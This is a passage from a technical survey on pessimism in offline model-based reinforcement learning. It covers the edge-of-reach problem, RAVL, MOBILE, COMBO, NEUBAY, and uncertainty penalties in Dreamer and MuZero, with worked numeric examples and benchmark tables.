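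In VLAW, Guo and colleagues deal with wrong videos by retraining. World models tend to be over-optimistic because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they run the policy on a real robot and fine-tune the world model on the results, including failures. They also fine-tune the reward model on the success labels from those runs. Across tasks such as stacking blocks and opening a book, VLAW raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and 11.6 of those points came from the imagined trajectories. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

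### Which errors does each method respond to?

In the experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, the vision-language model sometimes made a reward error by rewarding the robot arm for merely picking up the nut. An imagined video contains a dynamics error if it shows the nut landing in place when it would really have fallen on the floor. The table shows when each method's safeguard would respond to each kind of error.

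| Method | What the safeguard uses | Reward error | Dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ensemble | Disagreement among reward heads | Yes, unless the heads share the error | Only if the imagined state makes the heads disagree |
| CROP | Rarity of the action in the data | Only if the action is rare | Only if the action is rare |
| ROLeR | Distance to similar users | Yes, if poor neighbours cause the error | No |
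| DARLR | Change in the reward estimate | Only while the estimate is changing | No |
| WoVR | Keyframe starts and an updated world model | No | Yes, by making such errors less likely |
| HaWMPO | Hallucination score | No | Yes |
| VLAW | Reward model's probability of success, and retraining on real runs | Yes, if the probability is below the threshold | Through retraining, not through the threshold |

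## When must the penalty sit on the value head?

The safeguards in the previous section act on predicted rewards or on the imagined trajectories behind them, so they do little about errors that arise in the value head. Offline agents usually keep imagined rollouts short, often one to five steps, so that transition errors don't build up. The value head must then estimate the rest of the return, and a rollout may end in a state whose value the agent never trains.

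### Values that are never trained

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, lie in a row. In A the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or move right to B. In B and C it can step left or right. It can't leave D. All other rewards are 0, and the discount is 0.9. The best policy stays in A forever, which is worth 10.

The dataset contains only state A, and imagined rollouts last three steps. The agent needs at least one step to reach B, two to reach C and three to reach D. A rollout that goes straight to D contains three transitions: A to B, B to C and C to D. Training on each transition updates the value of its starting state, using the value of the state it ends in. No transition starts from D, so training uses D's value as a target but never updates it.

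Suppose D's value happens to start at 50. The updates then carry that number backwards:

| State | True value | Learned value | Best action | Learned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 36.5 | Stay | Right |
| B | 9 | 40.5 | Left | Right |
| C | 8.1 | 45 | Left | Right |
| D | 0 | 50 | None matters | None matters |

The agent walks to D and gets no reward. If D's value had started at −50, the agent would have turned back at C without losing anything. Because the agent picks the action with the highest value, an underestimate at D does no harm, but an overestimate spreads to every state before it.

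*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls a state like D *edge-of-reach* because some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but none can reach it earlier. D is a real state, unlike the impossible states that had hallucinated values in Dyna, and every transition and reward in this example is correct. A rollout of four steps would fix the problem here, because the agent could then act in D and learn that nothing follows. In a larger environment, the longer rollouts would have their own edge-of-reach states.

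With a neural network, the error can also grow. When training changes the network's value for C, it also changes the value for similar states such as D. Suppose the network always gives D a value 20 per cent above C's. Each update sets C's value to 0.9 times D's, so each round multiplies both values by 1.08. After 270 rounds, they have grown about a billionfold.

### Replacing the learned model with the simulator

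If transition errors were the main problem in offline model-based learning, a perfect model should solve it. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which gives the true next states and rewards, while keeping the short rollouts. They compared MOBILE, the penalised agent from *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with their own method, RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), which is pessimistic about values. The table gives D4RL scores.

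| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
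| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

A perfect model leaves no model uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty is zero. In these deterministic simulators, the MOPO and MOReL penalties are zero too. Sims and colleagues treat the result as a failure of all such methods, but in a random environment MOPO would keep some of its penalty, because it also penalises aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is also too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed.

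A designer with a perfect simulator would have no reason to use short rollouts, but the experiment uses one to remove every transition and reward error, leaving only the truncation. MOPO's theorem doesn't cover this failure because it leaves out errors in the value head.

The researchers also checked whether an unpenalised agent with a *learned* model failed because it exploited the reward head. On Walker2d medium-expert, the agent's value estimates rose beyond $10^{10}$. With a discount of 0.99, values that large would be accurate only if rewards were about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the imagined rollouts stayed below 10. On three datasets they averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96, against true rewards of 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96. Reward errors this small could still change which of two similar policies ranks higher, but they can't produce values in the billions.

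The most direct evidence comes from a toy task in which the agent moves around a plane. Its imagined rollouts lasted 10 steps and used the true dynamics, while real episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and collapsed. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at those states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states during training, the agent learned normally. They couldn't run the same test on D4RL because they didn't have the correct values, so the evidence that this mechanism dominates the benchmark is less direct.

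### Taking the lowest of several value heads

RAVL trains $N$ value heads, here written $Q^1$ to $Q^N$, which take an action as well as a state. Every head learns from the same target, which contains the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

In the four-state example, suppose the heads value D at 50, 20, 5 and −10. The target for stepping from C to D is then $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$, so the agent turns back. The heads' estimates for D differ because the heads have never trained on it, while training moves their estimates for A, B and C toward a common target.

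Taking the minimum across value heads penalizes uncertainty. If ten heads have independent, normally distributed errors, their minimum is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, and with 30 heads the gap is 2.04. Sims and colleagues started from a procedure that already had two value heads, and its values still exploded. RAVL uses ten heads on every D4RL dataset except one, which needed 30, and adds a training term that keeps the heads from becoming too similar.

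Like RAVL, the offline method EDAC takes the minimum over its value heads, but it has no world model, and its minimum penalises any action that differs much from the recorded ones. RAVL's heads train on imagined steps whose actions come from the current policy, so their estimates differ mainly for states at the edge of the rollouts. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. RAVL scored 74.9 on the mixed HalfCheetah data and EDAC scored 61.3, but EDAC did better on Hopper medium, with 101.6 against 90.6.

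With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. RAVL applies no penalty for transition errors in these runs. Sims and colleagues infer that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. A large enough penalty on the step from C to D would stop the agent, even though it measures nothing about D's value.

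The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. MOPO's penalty correlated with the spread of RAVL's value heads at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. The researchers point out that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach effects can dominate. They recommend combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty where transition errors are larger.

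They did so themselves on V-D4RL, a benchmark in which the agent learns from images and imagines rollouts in a learned internal state. They started from an offline version of DreamerV2 and took the minimum over five value heads. They also kept the offline version's dynamics penalty, which worked better than removing it.

| V-D4RL dataset | Offline DreamerV2 | With RAVL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, random | 28.7 | 29.7 |
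| Walker, mixed | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| Walker, medium | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| Cheetah, random | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Cheetah, medium | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| Average | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The pattern fits the theory, since medium and medium-expert data cover fewer states and should leave more states at the edge of reach. But most of the average gain comes from Walker medium, without which the average rises by only 0.3. Many scores also vary by 10 points or more between training runs. The result shows that value pessimism can work with internal states, but it is weak evidence that the edge-of-reach problem is widespread there.

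### MOBILE and COMBO

MOBILE also subtracts its penalty from a value estimate, but it measures a different kind of disagreement. For each transition model in an ensemble, it computes a target for the value head. In simplified form, with $s'_i$ as the next state predicted by model $i$, the penalty is

$$u(s,a) = \operatorname{std}_i\big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'_i)\big]$$

Suppose two models predict slightly different angles for a walking robot. If both next states are worth 10, the difference doesn't matter and the penalty is zero. If one is worth 10 and the other 2, because the robot is about to fall, the penalty is $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. The MOBILE paper argues that MOPO's penalty only loosely bounds the error in the value target because it ignores what the next states are worth. In the paper's experiments, MOBILE's measure came significantly closer to the true error.

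In the four-state example, though, every model correctly predicts that a step right from C leads to D, and they all use the same value of 50, so MOBILE's penalty is zero. The penalty would depend on D's value only if the models disagreed about reaching D or if it compared several value heads. To solve the edge-of-reach problem, the penalty must therefore measure uncertainty about the value, not just be subtracted from it.

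COMBO (Conservative Offline Model-Based Policy Optimization) doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, train the value head to give lower values to imagined steps and higher values to recorded ones, by minimising

$$\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\big[(Q(s,a) - y(s,a))^2\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in imagined rollouts, $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target, and $d_f$ mixes a share $f$ of recorded steps with $1-f$ of imagined ones. If a table stores the values, setting the derivative to zero gives

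$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

where $d$ is the distribution of recorded pairs. A pair that is equally common in both keeps its target. If the imagined steps in $d_f$ also follow $\rho$, a pair that occurs only in imagination loses $\beta/(1-f)$, however accurate or inaccurate the model is there. With $\beta = 1$ and $f = 0.5$, the reduction is 2.

Yu and colleagues prove that this makes the value estimate a lower bound on the true value, without the admissible error estimator that MOPO's proof requires. They also choose COMBO's settings without trial runs in the environment, by picking those that give imagined steps the lowest values relative to recorded ones. Sims and colleagues object that the theory behind COMBO assumes rollouts of unlimited length. In the four-state example, a reduction of 2 would lower the value of stepping from C to D only from 45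 to 43, far too little to make the agent turn back. However, Sims and colleagues did not include COMBO in their experiment with the true dynamics, where its penalty would not have vanished, so its performance there is unknown.

COMBO lowers the values of imagined steps uniformly, even where the model predicts well. In *DOMAIN*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use an extra network to estimate where the model is wrong, and lower values more at those steps. Their formula also gives extra weight to steps with high values, which an optimiser would choose. They report an average improvement of 1.8 per cent over earlier methods on D4RL, a small gain for the added complexity.

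### Reward errors that every value head learns

In RAVL's update, all the value heads receive the same reward $r$. If the reward head is wrong about a step that the agent often imagines, every value head learns the same mistake.

Suppose the reward head in the four-state example predicts 3 for stepping from B back to A, when the true reward is 0. An agent that shuttles between A and B expects 3 on every second step. From A, this is worth

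$$\frac{0.9 \times 3}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 14.2$$

which exceeds the 10 for staying in A. The agent visits both states constantly, so all ten value heads converge on about 14.2, and the lowest of them is still about 14.2. The agent shuttles back and forth and earns nothing. A wrong reward may make the heads disagree if it leads the policy into unfamiliar states, but nothing guarantees this.

RAVL's experiments don't test this case, because the true model came with true rewards and the learned reward head was accurate on the steps the researchers sampled. COMBO would lower the value of an imagined step with a wrong reward, but only by a limited amount and only if the step were rarer in the data than among imagined steps.

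A designer could pair each value head with its own reward head. If three reward heads predicted 3, 1 and 0 for the step from B to A, a value head trained on the prediction of 0 would rank staying in A above shuttling, so taking the minimum would have some effect. The pairing still fails when all the reward heads make the same error, like the five that scored the worthless plan C at 7.

### Can long rollouts replace pessimism?

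Another response to the edge-of-reach problem is to make rollouts so long that the value estimate at the end hardly counts. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) take this route in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* and dispute the general need for pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over many plausible models. The policy conditions on what has happened in the episode, so it can try an unfamiliar action and change course if the result is bad.

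The paper illustrates the idea with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The first machine pays 1 in half of the rounds, and the data contain no trials of the second. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine and earns about 50. Another agent tries the second machine ten times, then plays the better one for the remaining 90 rounds. It earns about 90 if the second machine pays 90 per cent of the time, and about 46 if it pays 10 per cent of the time. Trying the second machine therefore gains about 40 in the good case and loses about 4 in the bad one. The argument applies only when failed trials do little harm, so it would not hold if playing the second machine could destroy the agent.

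For longer tasks, Ni and colleagues extend an analysis by Sims and colleagues. If the value head is wrong by $\varepsilon$ at the end of an $H$-step rollout, the error at the start is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\varepsilon$$

where $\delta_j$ is the error in fitting each value update. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a five-step rollout passes on 95 per cent of $\varepsilon$, one of 64 steps passes on 53 per cent, and one of 256 steps about 8 per cent.

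This bound measures error against the policy's value *in the learned model*, so it leaves out any difference between the model and the environment. Longer rollouts shift the risk to the world model. The predicted rewards carry about 5 per cent of the total discount weight after five steps and 92 per cent after 256. At that length, a persistent bias in the reward head would affect almost the whole target.

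NEUBAY controls transition errors in two main ways. It normalises the features inside each transition network, which stops predicted states from growing without limit, and it ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the largest disagreement on any recorded step. Uncertainty therefore still limits how long rollouts run, although it no longer lowers the reward. MOReL also cuts off uncertain rollouts, but it then assigns a very low value to the future. Ni and colleagues note that this removes the need to bootstrap from uncertain states and explains how MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps.

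The experiments strongly support the claim that short rollouts are dangerous without pessimism. With the standard threshold, most tasks had rollouts of several hundred steps, and the average D4RL locomotion score was 80.1. Lowering the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data shortened the rollouts, and the score fell to 45.1. At the 90th percentile it was 22.5, and 16 datasets across all benchmarks scored close to zero. The value estimates in these failures were far above the actual returns, as the edge-of-reach account predicts.

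The evidence that pessimism is unnecessary is weaker. NEUBAY's average is below that of the best pessimistic model-based method on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

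It had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It did best on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where it was among the top methods on 5 of 7 datasets, compared with only 3 of 15 for narrow data of similar quality.

Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY's imagined rewards. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties left the average almost unchanged, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. But a suitable penalty raised the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and on Hopper random from 24.5 to 48.2. Substituting just these two higher scores would raise the D4RL average to about 86.4, above the best pessimistic method in the table. The researchers also tuned the other settings without a penalty and didn't retune them after adding one, which favours the version without it. On AntMaze, every penalty they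 tried made the results much worse.

It is also unclear how much adapting during an episode helps. A version of the agent without memory, which uses only the current state, scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and 66.8 on NeoRL, the latter slightly more than the full agent. Memory made a very large difference only on AntMaze. At least for locomotion, the long rollouts seem to matter more than the Bayesian idea behind them.

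NEUBAY also has other ways to restrain its values. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues used results from the true environment to tune the share of recorded data in training and the learning rate of the memory network. They say that a large share of recorded data softly restrains trust in the model, and that a low learning rate helps curb overestimation. Their definition of conservatism excludes the standard remedies for overestimation in online learning, so an agent could take the lower of two value heads and still count as non-conservative.

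Ni and colleagues also describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, which runs imagined rollouts for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and keeps an uncertainty penalty. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could reduce performance when it was light. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

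## How is pessimism added to Dreamer and MuZero?

Dreamer and MuZero both estimate a return by adding several predicted rewards to a predicted value. If a designer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, penalties on the imagined steps lower this estimate directly, but penalties on later steps lower it only if the value head also learns from penalised rewards.

### How much of a penalty reaches Dreamer's actor?

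An imagined rollout in DreamerV3 starts from a state in the stored experience and continues through a sequence of *latent states*, the agent's internal summaries of its situation. At each step, the reward head outputs $\hat r_t$, the value head outputs $v_t$, and the *continuation head* predicts $c_t$, the probability that the episode goes on. In a walking task, for example, the episode may end when the robot falls.

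The agent combines these predictions by working backwards from the last state, at step $T$:

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-m)\,v_{t+1} + m\,R_{t+1}\big], \qquad R_T = v_T$$

This is the *λ-return*, named after its mixing parameter, which the formula writes as $m$ because $\lambda$ is already the weight of the penalty. The return consists of one predicted reward and the value of the next state when $m = 0$, and of every reward in the rollout and only the last value when $m = 1$. In Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues train the value head to predict this return and train the actor on the difference between the return and that prediction.

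Suppose a two-step rollout has predicted rewards of 1 and 1, a value of 10 for the middle state and 12 for the last, and no chance of ending early. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$, the return from the second step is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. The return from the first step is $1 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 11.8) = 10.81$. A penalty of 2 on the second reward lowers the second-step return to 9.8 and the first-step return to 9.91. The first-step return falls by 0.9 because it weights the penalty by $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$.

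In general, if the value head stays the same and the episode is certain to continue, the penalised return is

$$\tilde R_0 = R_0 - \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (\gamma m)^k\, \lambda u(s_k,a_k)$$

With a discount of 0.997 and a mixing parameter of 0.95, a penalty five steps ahead has a weight of 0.76, and one 14 steps ahead has a weight of 0.47. These weights apply only to penalties within the rollout. If every step carried a penalty of 1, the discounted total over an unlimited future would be about 333, of which the penalties from $k = 0$ to $k = 14$ would contribute only about 10.5. The other 97 per cent has to come from the value head, so the value head must learn from penalised returns. Penalising the actor's imagined rewards but training the value head on ordinary ones would lose nearly all of the intended caution.

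The continuation head also affects the penalty. If it wrongly predicts that the episode will end, the return leaves out all later penalties and rewards. A large penalty can also teach the actor to end the episode, for example when the penalised future is worth −5 and an ended episode is worth 0. MOReL avoids this because its HALT state gives a negative reward at every step.

### Disagreement between latent states

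MOPO's penalty compares predictions of physical quantities such as joint angles. Dreamer often receives only camera images, so a penalty for it requires an estimate of uncertainty about latent states. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) describes LOMPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, as an extension of MOPO to image-based tasks. LOMPO reduces the reward by a measure of ensemble disagreement about the next latent state. The offline version of DreamerV2 to which Sims and colleagues added RAVL also applies its penalty to the reward.

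Latent disagreement is harder to interpret than disagreement about a joint angle. If training doubled every coordinate of the latent state and adjusted the heads to match, the agent's predictions would stay the same, but a penalty based on the distance between latent states would double. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends on the scale that the network happens to learn. The networks may also disagree about something that doesn't affect the reward, such as the background of an image.

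One remedy is to convert the latent states into rewards before comparing them. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and colleagues, 2025) does this with an ensemble in which each member generates its own sequence of latent states. A single reward head predicts the reward for each sequence, and the variance of those predictions measures the uncertainty. The variance ignores differences between the latent states that don't affect the predicted reward. But because all the members share one reward head, it can't detect when that head has learned the wrong reward for a state.

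Bierling and colleagues add the ensemble's variance to the predicted reward, rather than subtracting it, to encourage exploration. Suppose the ensemble predicts rewards of 0, 0, 4 and 4 for action A, and 1.5 four times for action B. A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Adding the variance gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 1.5, so the agent tries A. Subtracting it gives A a score of −2, so the agent prefers B. Adding the variance only makes sense if the agent can try A and learn from the result. The bonus sped up learning slightly on the Atari game Krull and had a small benefit on a ball-catching task, but each setting had only two training runs.

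### Dreamer 4 restrains the actor instead

Dreamer 4 learns offline and optimises a learned reward, which is the setting where a penalty seems most useful. Yet Hafner and colleagues leave the predicted rewards and values as they are and restrain the actor. A frozen copy of the policy that imitates the recorded players serves as a *behavioural prior*, and the actor's loss includes the term

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big] = \beta \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s)}$$

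averaged over the imagined states, with $\beta = 0.3$. The sum, called the *KL divergence*, is zero when the actor matches the prior. It grows when the actor often takes an action that the prior almost never takes. Suppose there are two actions and the actor chooses each half of the time. If the prior gives the first action a probability of 0.4, the term is about 0.006. If the prior gives it only 0.01, the term is about 0.48.

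The KL term penalizes an action for being unusual, regardless of how uncertain its reward is. It therefore discourages a rare action even when the reward head predicts the outcome perfectly, and does nothing about a common action whose reward the head overestimates. It also changes the action probabilities only in the state where the actor departs from the prior, whereas a penalty inside the return can discourage an action because it leads to an uncertain state ten steps later.

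A small reward penalty may not change which actions Dreamer 4 favors, because its actor uses only the sign of the *advantage*, the difference $R_t - v_t$. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two equally likely actions have returns of 10 and 12, and the value head predicts their average, 11. A penalty of 1 on the better action lowers its return to 11. Once the value head has adjusted to predict 10.5, both advantages have the same signs as before. The penalty doesn't affect the actor's preference until it exceeds 2 and reverses the ranking. In an actor whose updates depend on the size of the advantage, a penalty of 1 would already have weakened the preference.

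Hafner and colleagues take another precaution when training the world model. Half of their training sequences show a player completing one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. The policy imitates these successful sequences, but the transition model learns only from the other half, a uniform sample of the data, so that it doesn't predict success too often. Imagination training updates only the actor and the value head, so any error in the reward head stays uncorrected and the optimiser can exploit it throughout.

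The Minecraft dataset contains 2,541 hours of human play. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An imitation policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, rarely got beyond making sticks, although it used about 100 times as much data.

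Training in imagination improved on the imitation policy it started from, with larger gains on the harder items. Optimising predicted rewards therefore helped here, even without an uncertainty penalty. But the only agent in the comparison that trained in imagination also had the behavioural prior, so the results don't show how much exploitation the prior prevented.

The task set-up probably helped too. The agent's effective horizon of about 333 steps covers only 17 seconds of play, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts gives the agent one item at a time as its goal, so the value head doesn't have to estimate the whole route to a diamond.

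### Rewards and values in MuZero's search

MuZero uses its predictions in a tree search, both to choose actions and to produce training targets. The root of the tree is the latent state for the agent's current situation. Each simulation moves down the tree by choosing, in every latent state $z$, the action with the highest score:

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, and $N(z,a)$ is the number of times they took it. The *policy prior* $\pi(a|z)$ is the probability that the network's policy output assigns to the action. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. The search is therefore more likely to choose an action if it has led to high returns, has a high policy prior, or has rarely been tried.

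When the simulation reaches a state that isn't yet in the tree, the search adds the state and asks the value head for its value $v_T$. It then passes the result back up the path:

$$G_k = \hat r_k + \gamma\,G_{k+1}, \qquad G_T = v_T$$

Suppose the path has predicted rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the new state has a value of 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Working backwards from the new state, the returns are 11, 9.9 and 9.91, with the last belonging to the first action. If that action had a return of 8.09 in one earlier simulation, its new average $Q$ would be 9. After all the simulations, the agent favours the action taken most often in them.

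A designer can replace $\hat r_k$ with $\hat r_k - \lambda u_k$ in this calculation. Within one simulation, the penalty is then weighted by $\gamma^k$ at the root. With a discount of 0.997, this weight is 0.96 after 14 steps. The weight is larger than in Dreamer because the path contains no intermediate value estimates.

The search again relies on the value head for estimates beyond the new state. In the offline Atari version of MuZero, the target for the value head adds five recorded rewards to a later value estimate from a separate copy of the network. Neither part comes from the search, so a penalty applied only in the search would never enter the target. The designer would have to subtract a penalty there as well.

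Another difficulty is that a situation new to the agent can produce a familiar latent state. MuZero trains its latent states only to predict reward, value and policy, so two situations that are alike in all three can have the same latent state.

### MuZero without explicit pessimism

Schrittwieser and colleagues' MuZero Unplugged is the most serious challenge to the case for pessimism, because it learns offline, entirely from stored data, without any uncertainty penalty. It uses a procedure called *Reanalyse*, in which the agent takes a stored state, runs a new search with its latest networks, and trains the policy output on the visit counts from that search. As the networks improve, the same stored state yields better targets. An online agent can also mix these targets with new experience.

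Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero Unplugged on 46 Atari games, with 200 million recorded frames per game and the same settings as for online learning. A score of 100 per cent matches DQN, the agent that produced the data. MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265 per cent and matched or beat DQN in 44 games. The median was 156 per cent for Critic Regularized Regression, a specialised offline method that uses value estimates to filter out bad actions, and 54 per cent for imitation with MuZero's network.

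With that much data per game, a policy has fewer gaps to exploit. The researchers also tested five games with 1 and 10 per cent of the data, and compared MuZero Unplugged with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method without a world model that learns deliberately low values:

| Game | CQL, 1% of data | MuZero Unplugged, 1% | CQL, 10% of data | MuZero Unplugged, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 592 | 27,221 | 156 | 40,554 |
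| Breakout | 61 | 252 | 269 | 486 |
| Pong | 19.3 | −16.2 | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Qbert | 14,012 | 6,953 | 13,856 | 16,818 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 4,964 | 3,674 | 8,556 |

With 1 per cent of the data, MuZero Unplugged did much better on three games but lost badly at Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Its lack of pessimism is a possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two other methods that don't learn deliberately low values scored −13.8 and −6.9 at Pong. With 10 per cent of the data, MuZero Unplugged led on every game except Pong.

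These results show that an explicit penalty isn't always necessary for good offline performance, but the reward head may still be unreliable in some cases. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that if the data never contain some action, the agent can't learn its correct reward. They leave combining their method with penalties like MOPO's to future work.

The policy prior may explain part of MuZero's success. To test this, He and colleagues ran the search with the trained prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They replaced the value head's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that a good value head couldn't make up for a bad model. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search in the true environment.

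He and colleagues then measured the model's errors on the paths that the search explored in Cart Pole, and found smaller errors with the trained prior than with the uniform one. The trained prior favours actions that the agent often took while collecting data, and the model predicts those actions best. The prior therefore acts as a mild form of pessimism, although the agent never estimates its uncertainty. They compared errors directly only in this one simple task, at an early stage of training, but the failures of the uniform search are consistent with this result.

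This restraint weakens as the number of simulations grows. If an action keeps a fixed share of the visits, the part of its score that depends on the prior is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so it is about a quarter as large with 800 simulations as with 50. By contrast, the weight on Dreamer 4's KL term stays at 0.3 throughout training.

MuZero's prior also changes during training, because it keeps learning from the search. In He and colleagues' experiments, the search also collected the data, so the prior stayed close to the data. In MuZero Unplugged, a DQN agent collected the data, and the prior can move away from that agent's behaviour. He and colleagues' explanation for online agents may therefore not apply to MuZero Unplugged.

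An ablation by Schrittwieser and colleagues shows this problem in practice. When they trained the policy output to imitate the recorded actions, so that the prior matched the data, the search reached a median of 170 per cent, compared with 265 per cent when the policy output learned from the search. Staying close to the data was evidently too restrictive for this benchmark.

### Comparing rollouts of different lengths

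An explicit penalty for MuZero needs an uncertainty estimate, and the standard agent has only one model and one value head. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, get an estimate from these two parts alone. They compute the value of the same state several times, with rollouts of different lengths:

$$\hat v^{k}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_i + \gamma^k\, v(s_k)$$

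For $k = 0$, the estimate is the value head's prediction. As $k$ grows, the estimate depends more on the model. If the model and the value head were both perfect, all the estimates would be equal, so a spread among them means the model or the value head is wrong, or both are.

Suppose the value head predicts 10 for the current state. The model predicts a reward of 1 and a next state worth 10, then another reward of 1 and a state worth 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates of the current state's value from zero, one and two model steps are 10, 10 and 5.14. Their mean is 8.4 and their standard deviation is 2.3. A cautious agent could subtract the standard deviation from the mean and use 6.1 as the state's value.

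The estimates can agree and still be wrong. In the earlier four-state example, the agent wrongly valued D at 50 and spread this error to C, B and A. Rollouts of zero, one, two and three steps from A all give 36.5, so the penalty is zero. An overstated reward also goes unpenalized once the value head has learned from it.

This weakness matters more for Dreamer than for agents that train their value heads on real experience. Filos and colleagues note that Dreamer's value head learns only from imagined rollouts, which makes it consistent with the model. After enough training, it can be consistent with the model even when the model is wrong.

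They tested the signal in Muesli, a relative of MuZero that trains on real experience, using five video games with many levels. As they had hoped, the estimates disagreed more on unseen levels than on training levels, and the disagreement on unseen levels fell when the agent trained on more levels.

Filos and colleagues tested pessimism only in a small grid world whose training data left out one corner. A policy that avoided disagreement coped well when they made the environment more random. In their Dreamer experiments, they instead added disagreement as an exploration bonus on a walking task, where they set every reward below 0.5 to zero so that the agent rarely received any. Dreamer scored 80, planning with the mean of the estimates scored 210, and adding the bonus raised this to 330. The experiment shows that disagreement can guide exploration, but it didn't test whether avoiding disagreement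 keeps an offline agent from exploiting errors in its model.

### Passing uncertainty up the tree

A tree search can also calculate the uncertainty of a whole path from the uncertainty of its parts. Oren, Spaan and Böhmer (2022), in *E-MCTS*, extend the search so that it passes a variance up the tree along with each return:

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_k] = \operatorname{Var}[\hat r_k] + \gamma^2 \operatorname{Var}[G_{k+1}]$$

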